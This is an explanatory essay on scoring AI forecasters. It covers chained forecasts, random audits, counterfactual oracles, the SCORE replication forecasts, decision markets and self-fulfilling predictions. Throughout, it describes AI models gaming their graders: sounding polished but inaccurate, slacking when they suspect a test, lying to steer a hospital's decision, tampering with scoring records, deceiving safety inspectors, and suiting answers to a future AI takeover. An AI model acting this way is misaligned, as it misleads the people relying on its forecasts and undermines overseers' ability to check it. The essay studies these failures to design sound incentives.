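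Arun imagines an AI model in 2032 called Requiem, whose forecasts for the next month are excellent. In August, someone asks it who will win the presidential election in November, and its answer is more polished than usual but less accurate. During training, the developer could check only the forecasts that resolved within a month, so he had another model grade the rest on how good they looked. Requiem therefore learned to be accurate about the next month and to sound impressive about everything after that, even though it was capable of good long-range forecasts.

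Arun's solution is to ask about no more than one month at a time:

- On 7 August, the developer asks Requiem to predict its September forecast.
- On 7 September, he asks it to predict its October forecast, and scores the August answer against the September one.
- On 7 October, he asks who will win the election, and scores the September answer against the October one.
- On 7 November, he scores the October answer against the result.

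Suppose Requiem puts a candidate's chance of winning at 62% in August, 58% in September and 65% in October, and she wins. Each forecast is scored against the next one, and the last is scored against the result, so the Brier penalties are (0.62 − 0.58)² = 0.0016 for August, (0.58 − 0.65)² = 0.0049 for September and (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 for October. Each score arrives within a month, so even a model that optimizes only for the next month has an incentive to try.

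A rational forecaster in Requiem's place would give the same August answer whether she was predicting the election or her own later forecast. Suppose she expects a televised debate to move her forecast to 70% if the candidate does well and 50% if the candidate does badly. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her average September forecast is 60%, and so is her present probability that the candidate will win. If she expected her forecast to rise on average, she would already have a reason to raise it today. This equality between a rational forecaster's present forecast and her expectation of her later one is called the martingale property.

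The Brier score makes use of this property. Let X be the next forecast in the chain, or the result itself at the last step. The expected penalty for reporting q is

E[(q − X)²] = (q − E[X])² + Var(X),

where E[X] is the average value she expects X to take and Var(X) measures how much X varies around it. Her report affects only the first term, so she should report E[X]. In October, that is the probability that the candidate wins. In September, it is the October probability she expects, which by the martingale property is her September probability of a win. The same holds in August. Arun gives the argument in terms of mistakes. If the August model could foresee a mistake in the September forecast, the September model would have a reason not to make it, as long as it was equally good at noticing mistakes.

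In the comments on *Higher-order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggests chains of yearly forecasts for questions about 2050, with the last one resolving on the event. A reply points out that ordinary markets should already work this way in principle, because traders who expect the price to rise next week will want to buy now and sell then.

### The link to temporal difference learning

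Computer scientists have used the same idea for decades to train programs that play games, where a single win or loss comes after many moves. In temporal difference learning, the program estimates how good each position is and adjusts the estimate after every move, without waiting for the end of the game. Arun gives the usual rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the estimated value of the current position and V(s′) that of the next one. The reward r is whatever the program received in between, γ sets how much it discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment. In the election example, V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) the September one. There is no reward in between, so r is 0, and no discounting, so γ is 1. The rule then moves the August forecast slightly towards the September one, from 62% to 61.6% if α is 0.1.

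The main advantage of training on the next forecast is that it is a much less noisy target than the final result, provided that the next forecast is good. In the debate example, the September forecast differs from the August one by ten percentage points in either direction, a variance of 0.01. The election result has a variance of 0.24, given a 60% chance of winning.

Over many questions, the results first improve the last forecasts in each chain, which then improve the ones before them, and so on back to the start. This is slow for long chains. If a developer began yearly forecasts today on whether the rate of colds will halve by 2040, the chain would have fourteen steps, and for thirteen years every forecast would be scored against a later one that the result had not yet corrected. Arun therefore proposes the method mainly for models that can already forecast well and need a reason to do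 so. For those models, explaining the rules convincingly may be enough, even before any training.

### How a small bias grows

The chain can also pass errors back. Suppose a model likes to sound optimistic and adds a little to every forecast. Arun describes such a model as maximising its expected score plus a bonus that grows with the probability it states. With the Brier score, it might choose p to maximise

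−(p − m)² + 0.04p,

where m is the next forecast it expects. The best choice is p = m + 0.02.

Suppose the true chance of the event is 50%, and the chain has five forecasts, each 2 points above the value it is trained to predict. The last forecast is 52%, and the one before it is 54%. Going back from there, the others are 56%, 58% and 60%, so the first forecast is 10 points too high. A single direct forecast from the same model, scored against the event, would be 52%.

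Arun notes that under the log score, the bias grows exponentially instead of by a fixed amount. If the bias multiplies a small probability by 1.25 at each step, a 1% forecast becomes about 3% after five steps. This would matter a great deal for forecasts of rare disasters.

Training works against the bias, because each step produces an error that the developer can measure. But the penalty is weaker than for a direct forecast. An error of 0.02 adds 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, or 0.002 over all five steps, whereas a direct forecast that was 0.10 too high would add 0.01. The middle steps are less noisy, though. If forecasts typically move by 0.1 from one step to the next, the developer needs only about 1/25 as many questions to notice an error of 0.02 at a middle step as at the last step, where the outcome is 0 or 1. Arun expects training to remove such biases quickly, but says the extent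 will depend on the strength of the biases and the efficiency of the training.

Errors grow when the model adds to them at every step, for example by always expecting its next forecast to lean the same way. If the model's only problem is that it knows little about elections, the error doesn't grow, and its earlier forecasts will be about as poor as its last one.

### What the chain depends on

The method needs an outcome that the developer can trust. Arun considers a forecast of whether AI systems will seize power from people. After a takeover, the AI systems would decide who gets rewarded, so the last forecaster in the chain would have a reason to give whatever answer those systems preferred, and the earlier forecasters would predict that answer. Arun would therefore use chains mainly for events that resolve well before any takeover, or for early warning signs such as the failure of safety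 controls.

The measurement can also be flawed. In another of Arun's examples, a developer asks which technique will prove best at detecting AI systems with hidden bad aims, but measures success on test systems he has deliberately given such aims. The forecaster does best by naming the technique that will work on the test systems, even if it would miss hidden bad aims that nobody introduced deliberately. The panel of philosophers has the same problem.

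The model also has to believe that the developer will do what they say. If it thinks it is in a test and nobody will compare its August answer with the September one, it may go back to writing whatever looks good immediately. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping their promises to AI systems.

The forecasts become less reliable if the developer uses them to train something else. Suppose he rewards a second model whenever the forecaster predicts that it will pass future safety inspections. The second model may then learn to deceive the inspectors, and the forecaster will correctly predict that it will pass. Like any forecasting method, the chain also has problems when a published forecast affects the outcome.

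### A chain with no end

Some questions never get a final outcome. A developer could still ask a model every year what it will say next year about the welfare of people a thousand years from now, and score each answer against the next. The model could give the same answer every year, whether 5%, 70% or 95%, and never receive a penalty. Arun calls the final outcome essential because without it the model can predict anything as long as its later predictions agree.

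An honest model would do worse than one that ignores all new arguments. If a good new argument moves the honest model's forecast from 60% to 70%, its earlier forecast receives a penalty of 0.01, while the other model receives no penalty. The martingale property requires only that an honest forecaster's probability not be expected to drift up or down, and a forecast that never changes meets that requirement.

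Questions about extinction are no better. The last forecaster still does best by reporting zero, so the one before should also predict zero, and so on back to the first.

A developer could train the model on chains of forecasts that eventually resolve, such as those about elections, and hope that it still predicts its later views honestly when asked about ethics. This would again depend on transfer from questions with answers to questions without them, and the developer would have no score to check whether it had worked.

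Or he could end the chain with the panel's verdict. The earlier forecasts would then have a target, and the first score could come long before the philosophers had finished. But the forecaster who was 90% confident in a claim and thought the panel had only a 75% chance of endorsing it should still start the chain at 75%, however many steps it has.

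## Random audits by an expensive procedure

A developer may be able to pay eleven philosophers to spend a year on a few questions, but not on every question. In an audit, he runs an expensive procedure, such as the panel's year of argument, on a question and uses the resulting answer for scoring. If the model can't tell which questions he will audit, it has a reason to answer each one as if it will be audited. Tax offices rely on the same effect when they examine a few returns closely without announcing which.

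### Drawing the lottery after the forecast

Suppose the developer has 10,000 moral claims and can afford to audit 1% of them. This 1% is the audit rate. He proceeds as follows:

- The model states a probability for every claim, and the developer stores its answers.
- He draws about 100 claims by a lottery whose result the model could not have predicted.
- He convenes a panel on each of those claims and waits for the verdicts.
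- He scores the model's forecasts on those claims against the verdicts and trains it on the scores. The other 9,900 forecasts get no score, but people can use them.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why the claims to audit should be drawn at random after the forecasts are made. Developers usually train a system on labeled examples and then put it to use. Christiano points out that this can fail if the world changes and the examples become less relevant, or if the examples share an accidental pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. A developer who picked the audited claims in advance would probably choose well-known debates for which a reading list already exists. The model could then learn to think carefully about those debates and write whatever sounds good about everything else.

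Christiano's alternative, counterfactual oversight, is to label a random sample of the cases that the system has already handled. The model can't predict which of its answers will be audited, so it can't behave differently on those claims. Choosing the sample beforehand and keeping it secret would also work, but choosing it afterward removes any chance that the selection leaks into the wording of the question. Christiano thinks the full procedure is overkill for most present uses, and would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure lottery. He values it mainly because it shows that a safeguard that takes fairly few resources would still work with very capable systems.

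The guarantee concerns the model's average behaviour, and a small sample can miss rare failures. If the model gives absurd answers to 1% of the claims, there is a 37% chance that 100 random audits will miss all of them.

Christiano also describes the learner as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly", with the evaluator rating a few random cases. Most researchers would instead say that the system is trying to solve a problem and that the evaluator supplies helpful examples. In Christiano's terms, the panel's model is predicting how eleven philosophers would vote on all 10,000 claims, although they see only 100 of them.

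### The price of a small sample

Let S be the score that a forecast would get if the developer audited the claim, for example a Brier penalty of 0.2, and let r be the audit rate. Suppose he records S/r for each audited claim and zero for every other claim. The expected value of what he records is

r × S/r + (1 − r) × 0 = S.

The lottery therefore doesn't change which report is best. It does add noise, because the recorded value has variance

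r(S/r)² − S² = S²(1 − r)/r.

If the score S is 0.2 and the audit probability r is 0.01, the recorded score is S/r = 20 for about one claim in a hundred and zero for the rest. Its standard deviation is about 1.99, roughly ten times the score being measured.

He can reduce the noise with a baseline b, a guess at the score. He records b for every claim and adds (S − b)/r for the audited ones. The average is still S, but the variance depends on S − b instead of S. With a baseline of 0.18, he records 2.18 for an audited claim and 0.18 for an unaudited one, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.2.

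A forecast's score is usually hard to guess accurately before the audit because it depends on the verdict. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the verdict is yes and 0.64 if it is no, and no single guess is close to both. But training compares several of the model's answers to the same question, so one audit is enough to score all of them, and their scores then serve as baselines for each other.

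Suppose the panel endorses 80% of claims of a certain kind, and the model sometimes answers 80% and sometimes 70%. The 80% answer's squared error is lower by 0.05 when the panel endorses the claim (0.04 against 0.09) and higher by 0.15 when it doesn't (0.64 against 0.49). On average it is lower by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.08 per audit, so the developer needs 256 audits before the average difference is twice its standard error.

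If a year of a philosopher's time costs $100,000, an audit that takes 11 philosophers a year costs $1.1 million, and 256 audits cost about $280 million. At an audit rate of 1%, 256 audits would cover a set of 25,600 claims. Auditing every claim in that set would cost $28 billion. The developer would also have to find 2,816 philosophers, unless he spread the panels over several years. Auditing only a random sample doesn't shorten each audit, so he would still wait at least a year for the first verdict.

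The model learns only from the 256 audit verdicts. But people need forecasts for the other 25,344 claims, and because a lottery chose which claims to audit, the developer can use the audits as evidence about the rest.

Shorter audits can cost less in total, even if more of them are needed. A panel that meets for a week costs about $21,000. If the gap between its chances of endorsing a right claim and a wrong one is half as wide as the full panel's, correcting for its mistakes takes about four times as many audits, but 1,024 short audits cost only $22 million. The correction still can't remove an unsuspected prejudice about a particular subject. If philosophers need months of argument to get past such a prejudice, running more one-week panels won't replace a panel that sits for a year.

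The developer can also have a cheap AI judge give a verdict on every claim, use the resulting score as a baseline, and let the panel correct it on the audited claims. Suppose the model gives 80% to a claim that the AI judge would reject and the panel would endorse. The baseline is 0.64 and the panel's score is 0.04. The developer records 0.64 if he doesn't audit the claim and 0.64 + (0.04 − 0.64)/0.01 = −59.36 if he does. The average is 0.04, the same as the panel's score, so the AI judge's mistake doesn't affect the model's incentives. But the mistake adds a lot of noise on this claim, so the scheme helps only if the AI judge usually agrees with the panel. If they agree on 90% of claims, whatever the verdict, using the AI judge as the baseline cuts the lottery's variance for an 80% forecast from 8.2 to 3.6.

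Dividing by r also lets the developer audit some subjects more often than others. If he audits 5% of the claims about animals and 1% of the rest, he divides the animal scores by 0.05 and the others by 0.01, so neither group counts for more than its share.

### Spot checks in peer grading

The developer could leave 99% of the forecasts unscored or compare them with the forecasts of other models. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied a similar choice in large university classes where students grade each other's essays. A teaching assistant can grade a few essays reliably. For the rest, the teacher can either reward students whose grades agree or give every student the same fixed reward.

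Rewarding agreement works if every student reads the essays carefully, but students can also agree without reading, by all grading on something they can see at a glance, such as length, appearance or the number of grammatical mistakes. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme that uses only the students' reports, and doesn't require the teacher to know in advance how the grades should be distributed, can't guarantee that every student gets the largest reward when all of them grade honestly and carefully.

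A made-up example shows how much harm the comparison can do. Students decide whether an essay passes. A student who reads carefully agrees with the teaching assistant 80% of the time, and one who judges only by length agrees 50% of the time. Two careful readers agree with each other on 68% of essays, but two students who judge by length always agree. A match earns 100 points, and reading carefully takes effort worth one point.

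If unchecked essays earn a fixed reward, careful reading gains a student 30 points on each checked essay, so it is worth the effort once the assistant checks more than 3.3% of them. If unchecked essays instead earn points for agreement, a class that reads carefully does better than a class that judges essays by length only when the assistant checks more than 53%.

Gao and colleagues prove the general result for all the peer-comparison schemes they knew of that fit their setting. The fixed reward needs fewer checks and gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes honest grading a student's best choice whatever other students do. Gao and colleagues had already used a system of this kind in a large class over three years and report that it worked well.

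Language models can evaluate a claim using signals that take little computation, such as whether it sounds like something an educated person would say. Models trained on similar texts will tend to agree about this. If the developer scored unaudited claims by agreement between models, he would reward the models for learning to match other models' outputs, and he would need more audits to counteract this. It is better to leave the unaudited claims out of the training.

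### Keeping the forecast from the auditors

The auditors must not see the forecast before they decide. If the philosophers read that a very capable model gives the claim a 95% chance, some of them may vote yes for that reason. The model could then improve its score by making confident forecasts that sway the panel.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design that removes this incentive. An oracle here is an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. They worried that a sufficiently clever one would use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more power, and they deliberately assumed the worst about its abilities. Their counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

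- With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. A machine stores the answer where nobody can see it, waits until the true value is known, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
- Otherwise, the oracle gets zero and its operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of the quantity given that the forecast is erased and nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with a diagram of two worlds, the actual one and a copy in which nobody reads the forecast. Since the reward depends only on the copy, the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adds that the idea works for a system that predicts the next item in a sequence and has no reward to maximize.

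Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, because a company whose forecast was published made 70% of the profit it would have made without one, plus 60% of the profit the network had predicted. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network learned only from the hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the published forecasts did not, because it was predicting the profit each company would make if its forecast stayed hidden.

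An investor would want to know the actual profit, which requires other scoring methods. For the panel, the useful version is the one that hides the model's forecast from the philosophers, because a developer who wants to know what they would conclude doesn't want a conclusion they copied from the model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the answers they don't read. For example, asking an oracle whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. They also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict what will happen once people have read the second oracle's answer. For the same reason, a developer who hides one model's forecast from the panel must not show the panel another model's forecast instead.

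### What the design requires and leaves open

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) restates the idea in machine learning terms and lists four requirements. A simple calculation should compare the forecast with the answer, so that there is no person or complicated program to manipulate. The forecast must not influence whoever produces the answer. The model must keep learning while it is in use, so that it can adapt when the questions change. And it must learn from randomly chosen questions.

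He thinks Armstrong and O'Rourke go too far in calling their design safe, because several problems remain even if all four requirements hold. The model may do badly while it is still adapting to new questions. It may predict that a hostile government or AI system will control the scoring, and give answers that suit that future controller. It might conclude that it is in a simulation whose operators will change its scores. If it can't predict people exactly, it may fall back on an approximation that reasons like a person but has different values. Training that rewards accuracy on the current question may still produce a model with some other aim.

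In the comments, the AI researcher Alex Turner objects to the idea that a simple calculation can't be manipulated, because a physical computer does the scoring and a capable enough system might tamper with it. The discussion that follows distinguishes a model that aims for a small difference between its forecast and the answer from one that aims for a small number in the computer's records. The two behave identically until one of them gets a chance to change the records, so the developer can't tell from the scores which one he has. Wei Dai later noted that he had changed his mind about this part of the post.

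Another comment describes a problem that can arise when several groups use counterfactual oracles separately. Suppose three firms each have a model that forecasts the stock market, and each firm runs its own lottery. When the first firm hides its forecast, traders can still read the other two, so the first model learns about a market that oracles have influenced. The models may eventually learn manipulative forecasts from each other. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* also lists interactions between oracles among the factors that determine how safe the design is.

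The three firms could solve this by sharing one lottery, so that they all hide their forecasts on the same questions, but that would be hard to arrange between competitors. Even a single developer has a similar problem, since he publishes 99% of his model's forecasts. The philosophers who judge the claim about people a thousand years from now may not have seen the model's forecast for it, but they may well have read that the model gives 90% to a similar claim about people five hundred years from now. The developer could reduce this influence by grouping closely related claims in the lottery, so that he hides or publishes all their forecasts together.

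### Three thousand claims and few replications

In SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, researchers forecast whether thousands of published findings in the social sciences would hold up if somebody repeated the study with new data. Replicating a study in this way takes much more work than forecasting the result, and only a few of the forecasts were resolved.

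*Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for one half of the forecasting, called Replication Markets. From mid-2019 to mid-2020, participants would assess about 3,000 claims in monthly rounds of about 300. They would answer surveys and trade contracts whose value depended on the replication results. About 5% of the claims would eventually undergo a replication, which would count as a success if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

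Before the monthly rounds began, Gordon and colleagues held markets on the replications' overall success rate. The $4,320 in prizes could not be awarded until the replications were finished. They scored the accompanying survey with Liu and Chen's method, which doesn't need the outcomes.

In repliCATS, the other half of the forecasting, participants judged each claim, discussed it in groups and then judged it again. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, which presents the data, they covered 4,000 claims between 2019 and 2022, and the researchers combined their judgments in 38 ways.

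The programme reported its main results in 2026. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts, which covered 3,000 papers, with 37 independent replications chosen for having enough participants or data to detect the original effect. That is 1.2% of the papers, close to the audit rate in the example of the philosophers. The median share of the 37 classified correctly was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, each method had about a 76% chance of rating the first higher.

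These forecasts were better than guessing, but 37 outcomes are too few to show how much better. A success rate of 73% on 37 questions has a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 87%. The gap between the two methods is about two papers, and there is little basis for choosing among 38 ways of combining judgments. A related study of forecasts during the pandemic, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025), found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced groups.

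Programs did worse than people. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE also tried three automated methods, and none was consistently good at predicting which claims would replicate. The center then held a public contest, described in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. In the first round, ten teams used programs to forecast 132 claims, and none beat 0.25, the Brier score from always forecasting 50%. In the second round, with 15 teams and 130 claims, every team's best program beat that score. The organizers had given the teams data from existing replications to train on, so even a modest number of audits may be enough to learn something in this field.

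### Which questions got an answer

SCORE started with a random sample of papers, but the papers it replicated were not a random sample. The researchers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, balanced by journal and year, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. They then had to find teams with the right skills, money and equipment. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) write in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that "random sampling is lost" at this point. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the finished replications, presumably because a psychology experiment is often easier to repeat than a study of firms or schools.

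By the usual criterion, 49.3% of the 164 papers replicated, and participants in the 2019 survey had predicted an overall rate of 49%. This is impressive, but nobody knows what the rate would have been among the papers that no team tried to replicate. Tyner and colleagues note that it is easy to think of reasons why expensive studies would replicate more or less often than cheap ones.

A developer who audits moral claims will have the same trouble if some of them are too hard to audit. The panel might need confidential records to judge a claim, or specialists who refuse to take part. The audit rate for such claims is zero, so there is no S/r to record, and no weighting of the other claims can make up for the missing scores. The audits are then representative only of the claims the developer could audit.

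Even a finished replication can leave the answer uncertain. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined the statistical properties of these definitions in *Evaluation of replication success* and concluded that, with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a definite answer. More participants or further replications would reduce this uncertainty, and the random errors average out over enough audits.

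Averaging over many audits doesn't remove errors that all the audits share. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or a hidden design flaw. Suppose a questionnaire meant to measure happiness really measures how politely people answer. A finding based on it could replicate every time and still be wrong about happiness. A forecaster who knew this would get the best score by predicting a successful replication.

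The same problem arises with the fish-eating philosophers. If every panel shares the prejudice, the model gets its best expected score by predicting it, even if the developer draws the lottery fairly, hides every forecast from the panels and pays for a thousand audits.

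## Conditional and counterfactual forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the probability that a panel votes yes if it is convened. It works like a bet that is cancelled if the condition fails, and scoring it this way can still reward honesty.

Take the earlier question about a stock-market crash if the Democrats win the next election. Let c be the chance that they win, and p the chance of a crash given that they win. The forecaster reports q, and the developer records a Brier penalty only after a Democratic win. Her expected penalty is

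c[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)].

The factor c makes the whole expression smaller but doesn't change which report is best, so she should still report p. Her forecast for the market if the Democrats lose doesn't matter. The score also doesn't depend on whether q is consistent with her other forecasts. A smaller c does weaken the signal, though. An error of ten percentage points raises her expected penalty by 0.005 if c is 50%, but by only 0.0001 if c is 1%. If c is zero, every report has the same expected penalty, and she has no reason to prefer the honest one.

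### When the forecast decides the condition

People often ask for conditional forecasts because they are about to choose between the conditions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care unit deciding which patients get extra care. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it.

Suppose a model forecasts a patient's chance of death with and without extra care, the hospital picks the option with the lower chance, and the developer scores the forecast for that option against what happens to the patient. If both forecasts are honest, the hospital gives extra care, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the model instead reports a 91% chance of death with extra care, the hospital withholds the care. The developer can then score only the honest 90% forecast for death without extra care, and the expected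 penalty falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false forecast lowers the penalty because the patient's outcome is easier to predict without extra care.

Hudson builds on a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm. They showed that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive when a single forecaster advises a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best.

In a market, a forecaster may want to steer the decision even if both options are equally easy to forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. One trader knows that A's chance is 70%, and the market pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. If she reports honestly, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing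 because the market's forecast for B was already right. If she pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and she is paid for correcting A's forecast.

### Choosing at random

The decision-maker can fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the chosen option's score by its chance. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that this works for the same reason as dividing by the audit rate, which is that the expected total is the same as if the decision-maker had tried every option and scored every forecast. The forecaster can still influence the decision but gains nothing by doing so.

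Suppose the hospital follows the better-looking forecast with probability 0.95 and does the opposite with probability 0.05. Randomizing is not enough by itself. Without the weights, the honest model's expected penalty is

0.95 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.157.

If the model reports 91% for patients who get extra care, its expected penalty on those patients is (0.91 − 0.20)² + 0.16 = 0.664, but they are now only one in twenty. Its total is

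0.05 × 0.664 + 0.95 × 0.09 = 0.119,

so the lie still pays. With the weights, the developer multiplies the penalty by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, after the likely choice, and by 1/0.05 = 20 after the unlikely one. The honest model now expects 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and the dishonest one 0.664 + 0.09 = 0.754.

Chen and colleagues also prove that every option must have some chance of being chosen. Two experts who disagree only about an option that nobody will try have the same expected score for any report, so no scoring rule can lead both to be honest. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question from each exam. If students know that he never picks question four, they won't study for it.

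If the hospital creates these incentives by withholding extra care from one patient in twenty, about 3.5 more patients in every hundred will die than if it always gave the care. The scores also become very noisy. If a forecast gives a patient a 90% chance of dying without extra care, and the patient survives without it, the penalty is 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, where 20 is the weight. As the chance of choosing the unlikely option approaches zero, the weight grows without limit, and so does the amount that a market's sponsor might have to pay.

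Chen and colleagues consider asking an expert only to recommend an option, and rewarding the expert according to the outcome. The hospital could then always follow the advice, but it would have to put a value on every outcome and wouldn't learn the probabilities. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable stand-ins for each option's consequences, which also makes the lottery unnecessary. The experts then have a reason to predict the stand-in, even if it doesn't match the consequence the decision-maker cares about.

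### "Given that" and "if we made it so"

Even an honest conditional forecast may not measure a policy's causal effect. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives the example of a health measure that works but is politically possible only when many people are dying. A market could correctly forecast higher mortality if the measure is adopted than if it is not.

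Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose severe and mild winters are equally likely. In a severe winter, ten people in every 100,000 die without the measure and eight with it. In a mild winter, four die without it and three with it. The government adopts the measure in 90% of severe winters and 10% of mild ones. Expected deaths per 100,000 are then 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 in winters when it adopts the measure and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 in winters when it doesn't. But if the government had to adopt the measure every winter, the average would be 5.5, compared with 7 if it were never allowed to.

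An insurer who hears that the government has adopted the measure should expect 7.5 deaths, but a minister deciding whether to adopt it needs to compare 5.5 deaths with 7. If the government decided by coin toss every autumn, the conditional and counterfactual forecasts would agree, because severe winters would be equally common with and without the measure. So the lottery that stops a forecaster from steering the decision also makes her conditional forecasts useful to the person deciding.

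When a developer takes conditional questions from old news, the conditions were not assigned at random. Central banks cut interest rates when they are worried about the economy, so a model trained on what happened after cuts will learn to treat a cut as a bad sign. The model can then forecast well what follows a cut, but it would mislead a bank deciding whether to make one. Questions about randomized trials would give it some practice at predicting the effects of decisions, although there are far fewer of them and hardly any concern interest rates.

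### The dispute over decision markets

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to advise on decisions. He later gave the name futarchy to a form of government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets are used to choose the policies that will best achieve them. In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such markets estimate the probability of an outcome given that a policy is adopted, while decisions require knowing the policy's causal effect on that outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the same objection ten years earlier.

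Dynomight gives the example of a market that forecasts Tesla's share price if its board fires Elon Musk. Suppose traders think his replacement would be slightly better, but have heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates Musk and might wreck the company to hurt him. If she fired him, the rumour would look more likely to be true. The market's forecast could therefore be low even though firing him would raise the share price.

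Letting the prices alone make the decision doesn't avoid this, as Dynomight shows with a market on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands the same way every time, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. Whichever coin has the higher price when the market closes gets flipped, its contracts pay $1 for heads, and everybody who bet on the other coin gets a refund. If traders find out before the close which way B lands, a buyer of B can't lose, because either B always lands heads and she wins, or its price collapses and she gets her money back. Any price below $1 for B is therefore a bargain, even though B is slightly less likely to land heads than A.

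Dynomight also argues that no change to the payouts would fix this as long as the market cancels bets when the price is too low. Traders' beliefs about the cancelled cases can't affect what they are willing to pay, even though those beliefs bear on how good the option is.

A user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, set up the coin market, with B's nature to be revealed a day before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B soon rose to 90%. The article nevertheless defends futarchy, comparing the coin market to a gerrymandered election, a known failure that the system's designers have to guard against.

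Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that the price of B is badly biased. He says he has discussed the problem since 1999 and attributes it to a particular order of events: traders set a price, new information comes out, and then somebody decides. On Manifold, the bias had gone by the time the market closed, because everyone knew about coin B by then. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which, each day, the market has a one-in-thirty chance of closing and a one-in-thirty chance of revealing B's nature. A fair price x for B then satisfies

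x = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41x),

which gives about 74 cents. If the market closes first, it flips the worse coin. Hanson accepts this too. His solution is to hold a separate market just before each moment when a decision is possible, with three options: flip A, flip B or wait.

For real decisions, Hanson recommends announcing the time of the decision in advance and letting people with inside information trade, so that prices reflect whatever the decision-maker knows. His post *Decision Selection Bias* suggests that organizations randomly reject about 5% of the changes they would otherwise have adopted, since failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A reader asks whether traders would then have to bet on what happens given a random rejection, and I think they would. A market that covers all rejections mixes the random ones with those the organization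 made for its own reasons. An older suggestion of Hanson's avoids this problem. The organization rolls two dice, and if both show a one, it decides by tossing a coin. It looks only at bets that are conditional on rolling two ones, and it has to cancel these bets 35 times out of 36.

The two sides agree about the coins, and Dynomight thinks conditional markets are worth having as one piece of evidence among others. They disagree about how hard it is to ensure that the decision-maker learns nothing the traders don't know. Hanson thinks this is feasible and says he hopes to test it in laboratory experiments. A developer who convenes panels by lottery doesn't need to wait for the results, because the lottery doesn't use any information about the claims.

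### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A published forecast can also affect the outcome directly. Suppose a respected model forecasts that a bank will fail with probability q, and customers respond by withdrawing their money, so that the true chance of failure becomes 0.2 + 0.7q. The only forecast that is still correct after people read it is q = 2/3, which makes the true chance 2/3. But the model can get a better score by forecasting certain failure. This raises the true chance to 90% and gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.10, compared with 0.22 for the correct forecast.

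This happens because the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Normally the forecaster can't affect the second term, which is 0.25 for an even chance and zero for a certainty, but here she can reduce it by making the outcome more certain. Hudson cites a 2023 paper by Oesterheld and colleagues for the general point that proper scoring rules reward making outcomes more extreme. Hudson also cites it for the point that the best-scoring forecasts are usually not ones the forecaster would still believe after publishing them. For example, the bank model forecasts 100% when the true chance is 90%.

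A model trained only on past events can't affect them, so it gets no direct reward for influence. Hudson describes several ways it might come to exploit its influence anyway. It might search for whatever report has the best expected score. Developers might keep the models with the best records in real use, which would favour influential ones. Habits that were harmless in training might also lead the model to exploit its influence once people act on its forecasts.

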